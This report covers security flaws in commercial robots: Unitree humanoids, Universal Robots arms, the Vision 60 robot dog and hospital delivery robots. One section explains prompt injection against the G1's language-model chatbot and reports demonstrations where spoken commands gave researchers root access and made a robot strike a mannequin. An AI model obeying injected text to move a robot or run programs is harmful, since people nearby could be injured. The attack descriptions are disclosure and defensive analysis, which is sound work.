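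The audit describes the G1's security as the most mature its team has seen in a commercial robot, a more favorable assessment than most of the coverage suggests. One of its tables also lists the robot as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts the audit's own findings about keys built into every unit. The audit recommends defending humanoids with "Cybersecurity AI", which is also the name of software that Alias Robotics develops, so the company has a commercial interest in that recommendation.

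### Unitree's answer

PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* reports that the people who found UniPwn said they had emailed Unitree several times before publishing and had seen "no meaningful engagement". Piacente reports that Unitree replied once to the auditors at Alias Robotics and then stopped.

Unitree responded more quickly after publication. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it said on X that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon send out an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Customers' robots therefore did not yet have the fixes. MITRE lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 and Go2 firmware up to 1.1.8 as affected, which implies that later versions no longer had this flaw.

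### Taking over a robot by talking to it

UniPwn worked because the robot treated text as a command. Robots that hold conversations have a related weakness that is much harder to fix.

The G1 has a built-in chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model receives its developer's instructions and the user's words as one continuous input, and it has no reliable way to determine which it must follow. Prompt injection means wording an input so that the model follows it instead of the developer's instructions. The result may be no worse than an embarrassing answer if the chatbot can only write, but if it can also start movements or run programs, anyone who succeeds at prompt injection can use those abilities too.

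In December 2025, researchers demonstrated this at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. Their talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, described takeovers of Unitree robots through radio links, the company's cloud service and the robot's own language model. They reported that prompt injection gave them root access, and that a flaw in the cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

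The demonstration in Shanghai was at GEEKCon, another security conference, in late 2025. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes how a G1 on stage struck a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command. A team of security researchers had gained access to the robot's operating system and taken control of its motors, and the same attack then spread to other robots nearby. If the spoken words gave the team control, this was prompt injection with a physical result. But intruders who already have root access can also program a robot to react to a phrase, which would look the same to the audience.

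Programmers can prevent command injection by writing the software so that it treats a network name only as a name, and checking that it does so everywhere. Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and other text. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests makes attacks fail more often but doesn't rule them out. It is safer to limit what the model can do, for instance by letting it choose from a few harmless gestures and giving it no way to run programs. The robot can also authenticate whoever is speaking instead of obeying any voice in the room.

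### UniBLEed: a missing check in the cloud and flaws on the robot

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, after about three months' work on the G1. He had found two separate ways to get root access to the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a different model from the basic G1. The Russian security magazine Хакер reports in *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) that he reproduced the flaws on four robots.

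The first flaw, CVE-2026-76639, involves the chatbot, which accepts documents to use as background knowledge. The robot did not properly check where it stored these documents, so someone on the same network could plant a program that the robot would then run with root access. The attack does not require tricking the language model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.7 and notes that the attacker did not need to log in.

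The second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. Any nearby device could request a G1's secret key, but the robot sent it encrypted so that only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. This was a better design than the one behind UniPwn, because each robot had its own key and a stranger couldn't read it directly. But Unitree's servers would decrypt the key for anyone with a free Unitree account. They checked that the account was genuine but not that the robot belonged to it, the same mistake that DJI, Pudu and Yarbo made.

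With the key, an attacker could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup to make it join a network under their control. A memory-handling error in the setup software then led to root access. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme used the first flaw to make this last step reliable. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* scores the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7, lower than the first flaw's score, and rates the attack as highly complex. As in the Shark attack, each weakness might have looked minor by itself.

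Either route led to the computer that runs the G1's motors, cameras and speakers, so an intruder didn't need a separate attack on the motion controller. Laflamme said an intruder could then spy on people, make the robot shout obscenities, replace its AI models with ones containing a backdoor, or walk it off the premises. He also warned that an intruder could disable collision detection, and that a machine weighing about 90 pounds (40 kg) would do serious damage if it ran into a child. These are possible uses of root access, and he didn't report having done any of them to anyone.

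Laflamme also showed that a hijacked G1 could attack another one within Bluetooth range. He tested this on only two robots in the same room, so the test doesn't show how quickly the attack would spread through a warehouse, where distances vary and some robots may be switched off or have different firmware. The spread also depended on Unitree's cloud service, because the attacker needed a different key for each new robot. Unitree could therefore stop the spread from its own servers, which it could not have done with a worm based on UniPwn's shared key.

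### What Unitree fixed, and who confirmed it

Reports on the repairs disagree, mainly because they appeared at different times. Laflamme's timeline, quoted by Paganini, dates the new cloud ownership check to between 1 July and 6 August 2026, and most articles shorten this to July. Laflamme confirmed that the check stopped his attack, including the version that spread between robots. Owners did not have to do anything.

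The check does not revoke keys that the servers had already issued. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the cloud-assisted attack still works for someone with such a key or with access to the account linked to the robot. The entries from VulnCheck and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describe an attacker who needs no credentials. The attack required a free account even before the repair, so this description makes it sound easier than it was then and much easier than it has been since.

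The flaws on the robot itself needed new firmware. On 28 August The Hacker News could not verify that any released version fixed them. On 2 September Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but it was unclear whether owners could get them. In December Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack. The Russian article had probably relied on what was public a few days earlier.

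Laflamme, who found the cloud flaw, has confirmed its repair but has not tested that firmware. The missing test matters most for the first flaw, which an attacker could use over the local network without going through the cloud. Owners are protected from that flaw only if they install the new firmware and it works.

It is also uncertain which robots had the flaws. Paganini writes that the Bluetooth attack worked on any G1 within range, but Laflamme's findings concern the EDU model, and The Hacker News found no confirmation that they apply to other Unitree robots. Because the models share so much code, this lack of confirmation is little reassurance for owners of a basic G1.

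Unitree treated Laflamme much better than it had treated the finders of UniPwn. He described working with its security team as close to ideal. On 6 August the company paid him $5,000, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his total at $6,700, which may include a later payment.

Many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that about half of the database's entries on robots (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries on AI software.

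### Newer firmware, new flaws

It is unclear whether the G1 holds any security certificate. Neither MITRE's record of UniPwn nor VulnCheck's advisory on UniBLEed mentions one, so the G1 can't be used to show that a certified robot failed. Any G1 that Unitree has put on sale in the European Union since August 2025 should at least come with the company's own declaration that it meets the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment.

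A laboratory might well have caught UniPwn. The standards that DJI used for the Romo cover stored secrets and access control, so an assessor should ask about a key shared by every unit. The assessor would probably not have noticed the missing ownership check, because that flaw, like DJI's, was on the maker's servers.

Any such certificate would also have needed frequent renewal. UniPwn affected G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4, and Laflamme reports UniBLEed in versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. An owner who installed 1.4.5 to get rid of the old flaw therefore had both of the new ones. These may have been there all along, since the advisories list every version up to 1.5.2. Unitree's repair closed the UniPwn flaw that Makris and Finisterre had reported, but Laflamme then found a different one in the same Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup. Repairing a known flaw doesn't show that the code around it is secure.

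The update system that delivers the repairs also had a weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from February, describes a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. The flaw appeared to affect every product the company was selling at the time. A robot that can't recognise an altered update may accept an attacker's firmware. The Alias Robotics auditors had already recommended that buyers insist on digitally signed firmware, which lets a robot check who produced an update, and keep humanoids away from critical networks.

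The Go2 robot dog has gone through a similar sequence. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) reported a critical flaw in Go2 firmware 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, all later than the versions that UniPwn affected. It was another command injection, with a severity score of 9.4, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it.

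## Universal Robots factory arms: certified for safety, open to network commands

Universal Robots, a Danish company, makes "cobots", factory arms that can work next to people without a fence. Universal Robots (2026) reports more than 100,000 industrial deployments. Unlike the Unitree G1, these arms definitely have safety certificates from an independent laboratory. But in the spring of 2026 the company warned customers about two serious faults in the arms' software. One let outsiders take over the arm's control computer through a network service, and the other could make an arm move unexpectedly while someone stood next to it.

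### What the safety certificates cover

Universal Robots' certificate from TÜV Rheinland lists two standards. ISO 10218-1 sets out how a robot must protect the people around it, and ISO 13849-1 covers how reliably the circuits behind those protections must work.

*Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, a study by the security company IOActive, lists the arms' main protections. Each arm limits its speed, its momentum and the force it exerts in a collision. It can also limit a tool's angle, so that a sharp edge never points at a worker, and stay behind virtual walls called safety planes.

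The arm has two main safety stops. An emergency stop brings it to a controlled halt and then cuts power to its motors. A safeguard stop, which a sensor might trigger when someone walks into the work area, halts the arm but leaves the power on. ISO 10218-1 calls this a "protective stop". Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* notes that the company also uses that term for stops unrelated to safety, so it may have a different meaning in a manual than in the standard.

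Under ISO 13849-1, each safety function gets a performance level from a to e, based on the estimated chance that it will fail dangerously in any given hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the one on the arms' certificate, normally requires level d. That means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. The safety function must also keep working after any single fault, which usually means building it twice.

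Engineers calculate these figures from how often components break and what share of faults the system detects by itself. The method works for random faults because two circuits rarely break by chance in the same hour. But an attacker who can change a speed limit doesn't need a component to break, and the second circuit doesn't help if it receives the same altered limit. *Industrial Robotics and Cybersecurity* (2025), published by the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, warns that cyber threats can undermine the safe use of robots.

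The arm's certificate also doesn't cover the finished installation. An integrator, the company that installs the arm in a factory, adds the gripper and surrounding machines, chooses the safety limits and protects them with a password. *General Cybersecurity*, a page in Universal Robots' manual, also makes the integrator or other qualified staff responsible for assessing security risks. A factory that skips this assessment may have a certified arm on a network that nobody has checked for those risks.

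### A network service that ran strangers' commands

PolyScope 5, the software on many Universal Robots arms, includes a network service called the Dashboard Server. Other machines can use it to load, start and stop the arm's programs. On 11 May 2026 the company published *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory about a command injection flaw in this service, similar to the one in Unitree's robots. The Dashboard Server passed text from the network to the operating system without checking it properly.

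The flaw scored 9.8 on one version of the CVSS scale and 9.3 on a newer one. The attacker did not need to log in. The passwords that protect the settings on the arm's screen were no defence, because the attack bypassed the screen.

Universal Robots says a remote attack requires that someone has enabled the Dashboard Server and that the attacker can reach its port, the numbered entry point through which it accepts network connections. The company adds that its arms are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet and that a factory's firewall normally prevents this.

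Vera Mens, the researcher at the security company Claroty who found the flaw, was less reassuring about the second condition. She told SecurityWeek, in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, that factory networks are often "flat", meaning that any machine on them can reach any other. An intruder who takes over one office computer may therefore be able to reach the arms. Mens described the control box as a general-purpose Linux computer cabled to various other equipment. In her view, an attacker would gain at least complete control of one arm, and at worst control of a whole fleet and the machines attached to it. CISA judged that an attacker could automate the attack, according to the flaw's record at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database.

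PolyScope 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. The company advises customers who can't update immediately to put the arm behind a firewall, accept connections only from trusted computers, and switch off the Dashboard Server if they don't use it.

On Friday 8 May, NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* (2026) wrongly listed only software versions before 5.21.1 as vulnerable. By Monday, the CVE record gave the correct cutoff, 5.25.1. An owner with a version between the two who checked over the weekend would have concluded that the arm was safe.

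### Has anyone used the flaw?

Sources differ on whether the flaw has been used in real attacks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, calls it "confirmed to be exploited in the wild" but gives no victim, date or source. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) on 14 May.

Later evidence also points to no known attacks. OffSeq's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* (2026), a tracking page for the SecurityWeek article, reports that as of 30 October the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, two widely used public collections contained no attack code for it, and OffSeq's own sensors had recorded no attack traffic. The headline of TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* refers to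 industrial robots "targeted by malware", but the article describes no malware and repeats that CISA knew of no exploitation.

The Positive Technologies entry may be a mistake. Its warnings about robot fleets and poorly divided networks closely resemble what Mens told SecurityWeek, so its writer may have relied on press coverage rather than an incident. Still, a lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attack has happened when the target is a factory arm than when it is a website. OffSeq's sensors would probably not detect an attack that stays inside a factory's network, and the factory might mistake the attack for a breakdown.

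### The safety notice, condition by condition

Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), sent out on 24 March, seven weeks before the advisory, covers a different fault that the company found in its own testing. The notice applies to versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 and warns of serious injury or death, but it describes the probability as low and mentions no reports from customers. Five things have to happen together for the danger to arise.

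The arms leave the factory with their network ports closed, so if a port is open, a user must have opened it by hand. This isn't necessarily careless, because a production line may need an open port to exchange data with the arm.

The services behind those ports must be running even though the arm's screen shows them as disabled, which was the software fault. The firewall still blocked connections to closed ports, but once a user had opened one, the screen could give the false impression that nobody could connect.

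When a worker controls the arm with its teach pendant, a handheld control panel, the arm should ignore commands from anywhere else. In the affected versions, some of those services also kept accepting remote commands.

A worker must be using the teach pendant in manual mode and standing within reach of the arm. This is normal, because people often program these arms by standing next to them and trying out movements.

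Finally, someone outside must connect to the service and make the arm move. The notice calls this person "an external party" and doesn't say they must be malicious. A colleague who starts a program from another computer, thinking the arm is free, could injure the worker as badly as an attacker could.

The low probability makes sense for accidents, in which all five conditions have to coincide by chance. It is less convincing for an attack, because an intruder on the factory network connects deliberately and can keep trying until a worker happens to be next to the arm.

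This fault also concerned something that the safety certificate covers. ISO 10218-1 requires that no other source can start the robot's motion while a person is controlling it from the pendant. The laboratory may have missed the fault, but it seems more likely that a later release introduced it, because the affected versions begin at 5.17.0 and the company's long-term-support releases did not have it. The command injection, by contrast, was a kind of security flaw that the 2011 edition of the standard did not require laboratories to look for.

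### Do the two faults have the same cause?

The advisory and the safety notice probably describe different problems, although both involve network services and version 5.25.1 fixes both. The advisory covers a command injection flaw, which arose because the Dashboard Server didn't check text before passing it to the operating system. The safety notice covers two other faults, in which the screen misreported which services were running and some services ignored the switch to local control. An attacker could use the command injection with nobody near the arm, whereas the danger in the safety notice came from ordinary movement commands arriving at the wrong moment.

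The advisory and the safety notice, which don't mention each other, also list different affected versions. The advisory covers every version of PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1, while the safety notice leaves out versions before 5.17.0 and exempts the long-term-support releases.

The two faults may nevertheless have made each other worse. According to the advisory, an attack works only if someone has enabled the Dashboard Server on the arm's screen, and owners who can't install the update can protect themselves by disabling the server there. But according to the safety notice, services in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 could be running when the screen showed them as disabled. The notice doesn't name these services, but if the Dashboard Server was one of them, disabling it on the screen would not have reliably protected those versions. For these arms, closing the port or installing the update is therefore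 safer than relying on the switch.

Customers who acted on the safety notice installed 5.25.1 to prevent an accident. The update also removed a critical security flaw that the company had not yet announced.

### What a separate safety controller can still prevent

The control box for these arms contains a safety board as well as the Linux computer. The board monitors the arm's position, speed and force, and stops the arm if any of these exceeds a limit. Someone who takes over only the Linux computer can choose where the arm goes, but the board should still stop it if it moves too fast or crosses a safety plane. An emergency button wired to the board should also still work. This is an advantage over a robot like the G1. Laflamme warned that an intruder with root access to the G1 could disable its collision detection.

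The safety board cannot detect whether the factory intended a movement. According to IOActive, the hazards that Universal Robots asks integrators to consider include sharp tools piercing the skin and bones breaking between a heavy load and a hard surface. An intruder could cause some of these injuries without exceeding any limit, especially if the integrator had set the limits high because a fence normally keeps people away. IOActive cites a study from the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, which found that even the UR5, one of the smaller models, can fracture a skull at slow speeds.

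The board also doesn't protect the rest of the factory. An intruder could stay within every limit and still ruin the products, copy the arm's programs or use its computer to attack other machines.

A more basic weakness is that integrators enter the safety board's limits on the arm's screen, which the main computer runs. In IOActive's 2017 demonstration, a researcher combined six vulnerabilities to change the safety limits over the network and disable the safety planes, emergency buttons and sensors. Integrators often write down a number so that they can notice altered settings, but it would not have revealed this change. Universal Robots included unauthorised changes to the safety settings among the hazards for integrators to assess.

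For the demonstration, the researcher ran the arm's real control program in a simulator that Universal Robots provides. The result is good evidence that the main computer would have accepted the false limits, but weaker evidence of how a physical safety board would have responded.

Neither Universal Robots nor CISA says whether an intruder who exploited the 2026 flaw could also change the robot's safety settings. A password on the settings screen isn't enough to rule this out, because someone who controls the operating system may not need the screen. Requiring someone to press a button on the robot before the safety board accepts new limits would be safer, because an intruder on the network could not press it. The board's software would also need protection, because on Mobile Industrial Robots' machines the flaw was in the safety computer.

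### What has changed since 2017

Two studies in 2017 drew attention to the security of factory robots. Quarta and colleagues altered an ABB arm, which still reported normal operation. This showed that an attacker could mislead the operator as well as move the machine. IOActive examined robots from six companies, including Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*.

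IOActive reported the flaws in January 2017, but Universal Robots had not patched them when the researcher published the demonstration months later. In 2018 CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, a US government advisory, described two flaws that Quarta and colleagues had reported in an older version of the arms' software. The software contained a built-in password, and it ran programs from anyone who could reach it over the network. The second flaw, which IOActive had already disclosed, also scored 9.8. The advisory lists no software update. Universal Robots advised its customers to restrict access to the arm, use a firewall and connect the arm to a network only if necessary.

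That advice left the flaws in place. *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022), which is very critical of Universal Robots, reports that the flaws from 2017 still affected most of the company's robots in 2021. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes prototype ransomware for the older UR3 arm and says that Universal Robots had not answered the researchers' reports.

The company handled the 2026 flaw much better. Mens reported it through an official channel, and the repaired version was available before the advisory came out. Universal Robots' *Teradyne Robotics underscores commitment to cybersecurity with CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) status* announces that the company and its sister company, Mobile Industrial Robots, have also joined the CVE programme. They can now assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so customers get the information directly from the manufacturer. That information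 still needs checking, because the record that initially gave the wrong version number came from their parent company, Teradyne Robotics.

In 2017, IOActive reported that the Dashboard Server on Universal Robots' older arms responded to users who had not logged in. Nine years later, the service of the same name on a newer generation of arms still accepted connections without a login, and Universal Robots still told customers that the robot's security depends on the security of the network.

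The arms are also becoming more connected. In September 2026 Universal Robots introduced a new generation with a controller that can join several networks at once and link to outside AI computers. It runs PolyScope X, a newer operating system that did not have the fault described in the safety notice. The company advertises "cybersecurity compliance" for PolyScope X, but its announcement doesn't name a security standard.

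### A certificate for the process and a certificate for the product

Universal Robots' security certificate covers its parent company's development process, not the arms. The certificate is based on the standard IEC 62443-4-1, which includes assessing threats, testing security and dealing with reported flaws. Universal Robots' *Data security and customer resilience* gives the company's rating as Maturity Level 2, the second of four. At that level, a manufacturer has written procedures and trained staff but may not yet have used every procedure on a real product.

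This certificate's exact date is uncertain, which makes it hard to relate to the two faults. The file name on the company's download page contains the number 164_01_26. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/CSM 122.02/25* (2025), issued to Mitsubishi Electric in the same series, has a number ending in 25 and dates from March 2025. The Teradyne Robotics certificate therefore probably dates from 2026, but it could be from before the safety notice or after the advisory.

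In either case, the certificate probably came too late to affect the vulnerable code. The advisory covers every earlier version of PolyScope 5, which has been on sale since 2018. The certificate is more relevant to how the company handled the faults. Its own testers found one, and it accepted an outsider's report of the other and fixed it before publication. A good development process should do roughly this, although a better one would have caught the command injection years earlier.

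KUKA's certificate covers the product itself. Its standard, IEC 62443-4-2, sets technical requirements such as authenticating users and checking input from outside. An assessor would therefore have to consider both of the mistakes behind CVE-2026-8153, the missing login and the unchecked text. The assessor could still miss such a flaw in a large program, but would be more likely to find it than someone auditing the company's procedures.

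The certificate is at the second of four levels. In KUKA (2026), the company's American branch explains this level as protection against deliberate attackers with limited resources and expertise. A well-funded criminal group or an intelligence agency may have much more of both.

Another manufacturer, Techman Robot (2026), announced in October that one of its series of arms had also reached Security Level 2 in an assessment by the testing company DEKRA. *IEC 62443 Compliance Assessment for the Universal Robots UR3e* describes a more limited check, in which the security company Alias Robotics used its own AI software to compare the arm with the requirements for Level 1. The check did not result in a certificate.

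Safety certificates may also become more informative about security as the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 replaces the 2011 one. The new edition covers cybersecurity only where it affects safety, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. When SGS tested Dobot's arms against the cybersecurity requirements, its checks included access control, port management and the protection of settings. A laboratory that does this properly would have a good chance of noticing a service that is running when the screen shows it as disabled. However, SGS also helped Dobot refine the design during the assessment, so its judgment was not entirely independent.

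KUKA says its new system meets the 2025 edition and the EU's new Machinery Regulation. It announced its security certificate two months after Universal Robots' advisory, so there has been little time to see how well the certified product resists attack. Factories that run older KUKA arms on different software cannot rely on the certificate.

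## How outsiders can stop a robot or lock out its operator

Stopping a robot takes less control than steering it. An outsider can put a robot out of action by crashing its software, deleting the owner's account, jamming its radio link or triggering its emergency stop. An outsider who wants to steer it has to send commands that it accepts, and usually needs to see where it is going.

Safety engineering makes it easier for outsiders to stop a robot. For most robots on the ground, standing still is the safest response to a problem, so designers make them stop when a sensor fails, a message arrives late or a person comes too close. Designers accept some unnecessary stops, which might waste a few minutes, because someone could lose a hand if the robot failed to stop when it should. But a saboteur can trigger unnecessary stops deliberately and repeatedly, and a robot that works exactly as certified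 will stop every time.

### The Vision 60 robot dog

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot from the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics. Ghost Robotics (2025) names the US Marine Corps, Army and Air Force among its users. The robot weighs 105 pounds (48 kg) and costs about $160,000, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). Operators can steer it from a safe distance using its video feed. During an armed standoff in August 2025, Pennsylvania police used one to ram a back door, and the distraction helped officers enter the house safely.

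On 27 July 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. An attacker would have to be on the robot's own Wi-Fi or local network to exploit them, so the flaws do not let someone in another country reach every Vision 60 at once.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-12989, had a severity score of 8.7. The robot's administration page required no login, so anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could watch the cameras, move the robot, change its sensor settings, and use the controls that pause or stop it, including the emergency stop.

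An emergency stop button on a factory arm has no password and shouldn't have one, because a person who sees a colleague in danger must be able to press it at once. This is safe because only someone standing next to the machine can reach the button. If a maker offers the same function over a network, people elsewhere may be able to reach it too, so the robot has to check who is sending the command. The check must also be very reliable, since an authorized operator whose login fails in an emergency can't stop the robot.

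CVE-2026-12990, which scored 7.7 for severity, let someone with a modified copy of the app connect unnoticed while the real operator was using the robot. The intruder could watch the live video and control some functions without disconnecting the operator. This is more useful for spying than for disabling the robot, but it could make sabotage harder to recognise, because an operator who is still connected may blame an unexpected halt on a fault.

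The third flaw, CVE-2026-12991, also scored 8.7 and let an attacker lock out the operator. The app and the robot did not cryptographically verify who had sent their messages or whether anyone had altered them. An attacker on the same network could get between the two, disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. An operator might recover from a single false emergency stop by restarting the robot, but after a lockout, someone might have to walk up to the robot and switch it off by hand. At an armed standoff, that could expose them to the danger police sent the robot to avoid.

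Getting onto the robot's network may not have been very hard. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from the previous autumn, reported that an older version of the app contained the robot's encrypted Wi-Fi credentials, and that an attacker with physical access to the robot could plug in their own Wi-Fi access point. It is unclear whether either route still worked in the version that the 2026 advisory covers. The most serious of the older flaws, which scored 9.2, let an attacker imitate the operator's tablet and take full control, and the researchers were still finding missing authentication nine months later.

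No fix has appeared in public. The 2025 and 2026 advisories both state that "no solution has been reported". The official record of CVE-2026-12989, which INCIBE also wrote, tags a link as "patch", but the link leads back to the advisory, so a website that relies on the tag could wrongly report a fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability-tracking service, still listed no solution in November, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the same on 4 December. However, both repeat INCIBE's wording and would miss any update that Ghost Robotics had sent directly to its customers. None of these sources reports an attack that used the flaws.

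### Ransomware for a factory arm

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer, encrypts its files or does both, until the owner pays. In December 2019 Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial robot ransomware*, presented Akerbeltz, which they call the first known ransomware for industrial robots. They built it at Alias Robotics as a demonstration and did not release the code. Their target was a UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots' older generation. (IOActive had already demonstrated ransomware on Nao, a small social robot.)

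Akerbeltz used flaws that the manufacturer had not fixed, and could enter over the factory network or through a USB port on the teach pendant or inside the control box. Once it had root access, it disabled the default safety configuration, changed the login and closed the network services that the owner might have used to regain control. A message then covered the teach pendant's screen, and most functions stopped working. The software also encrypted the programs that control the arm.

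Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that this makes the arm "totally useless", but that is true only until someone restores it. They don't report trying to restore it from a backup. A factory with clean copies of the software and its own programs would probably recover much sooner than one without. When the researchers confronted Universal Robots' representatives in person, the representatives said that the robot "is designed to be open".

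Such an attack doesn't damage the arm, but it can still cost the owner a lot of money. If the arm loads a machine in the middle of a production line, the rest of the line may have to wait for it. The encrypted programs may have taken engineers weeks to create, because they have to teach the arm each position and test it. Under Universal Robots' safety instructions, which the paper quotes, if anyone changes a safety setting, the whole robot system counts as new and its risk assessment needs updating. Akerbeltz disabled those settings, so even an owner who paid the ransom and got the arm back would have to repeat part of the safety approval before using it next to people.

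Criminals can cause much of this disruption without gaining access to a robot. The industrial security company Dragos counted 1,140 ransomware incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, 747 of them in manufacturing, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs don't need control system access to disrupt industrial production* (2026). One victim, the Australian sugar producer Mackay Sugar, stopped milling at two of its three mills in June. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had reached the machinery, and could not tell whether the attack or the company's precautions had caused the stoppage.

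The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems in 2025 to contain a cyberattack. ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover "did the right thing" shutting down systems* reports that workers at two English plants were sent home or told to stay away. A factory robot that works perfectly can still stand idle when the office computers can't send production orders to the plant.

### Hospital robots with a shared control server

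Stopping a hospital robot can delay medicine. Aethon's TUG robots carry drugs, meals and supplies through hundreds of hospitals, and in April 2022 the security company Cynerio published five flaws in the server that controls them. Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5* (2022) describes how one of its researchers, while installing the company's product at a hospital, noticed odd network traffic from a lift that was communicating with the TUG server. The server coordinates the robots with the building's lifts and doors.

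The worst flaw, which scored 9.8, let anyone who could reach the server command the robots without logging in. An attacker could cancel a robot's tasks, drive it around, open its medicine drawers or switch off the laser it navigates with. Another flaw let an outsider create administrator accounts and delete existing ones, which would lock the hospital's staff out of the control system for the whole fleet.

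CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* lists the account flaw with a CVSS score of 8.2 and no effect on availability. Anyone using CVSS scores to find flaws that could disable a robot would therefore have underestimated this one, as they would have with UniPwn.

The hospital where Cynerio found the flaws had kept its robots off the internet, but Cynerio found several other hospitals with exposed servers and reports that it could control their robots from its own laboratory. It says its researchers did not try most of the harmful actions they list, because that would have been dangerous. The demonstration is strong evidence of remote access, but nobody tested the scenarios in which patients miss their medicine.

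Aethon worked with Cynerio before the flaws were published and fixed them in version 24 of the server software. Some hospitals also needed new robot firmware and an updated operating system. While installing the patches, Aethon changed the firewalls at hospitals known to have exposed robots so that outsiders could no longer reach them. CISA reports that Aethon checked every site where the product was in use, and that there was no known public attack code for the flaws. A repair this thorough would be much harder for a company that has sold a million vacuums than for one with hundreds of hospital customers.

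### Jammed radios and failed servers

An outsider can also cut a robot off from its operator by jamming, which requires no vulnerability and works even if the robot's software certificate is accurate. A jammer is a transmitter that fills a radio channel with noise, so the robot can't pick out its operator's signal. Encryption and authentication don't help, because they determine which messages the robot accepts, and jamming keeps readable messages from arriving.

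Designers can make jamming harder by letting a robot change channels, use an antenna that favours signals from one direction, or switch to a second kind of link. The Vision 60, for example, can connect over Wi-Fi or a 4G mobile network, so a jammer might have to block both. But anyone close to the robot with a strong enough transmitter can still jam it, because other transmitters can use the same frequencies as its radio.

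A failed cloud service has a similar effect on a robot that depends on it, and can affect a whole fleet at once. The cause may be an attack that overloads the maker's servers, a botched update or a power cut, none of which the owner can fix. A laboratory that tests the robot while the servers are working learns little about how often they will fail, but it can disconnect the robot during the test to see how it responds. A useful certificate would state that response and how long the robot can sustain it.

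### Whether to stop, continue or return

A robot that loses its connection can stop, continue alone or return to its base, and the best choice depends heavily on where it is.

In a hospital corridor, stopping is usually safe for the people nearby. Stopping is worse if the robot is blocking a fire door or standing in a lift, or if a ward is waiting for the drugs it carries. A delivery robot that navigates with its own sensors could continue alone until it needs a lift or a locked door that only the server can open. Returning to base prevents strangers from taking the medicine but has the same problem with lifts and doors. A sensible compromise is to finish the trip if the route is clear, and otherwise to wait at the side of the corridor and call for help with a light or a sound.

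Stopping on a road can itself be dangerous. In the spring of 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some in fast-moving traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police knew of no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction".

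San Francisco had a similar problem in December 2025, when a substation fire cut the power to traffic lights. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo's driverless taxis should have treated each dark light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. Many stayed where they were. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises the magazine Fast Company's investigation of city documents, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. The remote staff who normally help cars that can't proceed on their own had too many requests, and about 60 cars had to be moved by hand. One taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

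Continuing to drive has risks. In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in six US cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads, one of them into water almost as high as its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Returning to base means a long drive with the original problem unresolved. If a car has lost only its connection and its sensors still work, pulling over at the next safe place is better than continuing, returning to base or stopping in its lane. If its sensors have failed, it may have no better option than to slow down and stop in its lane.

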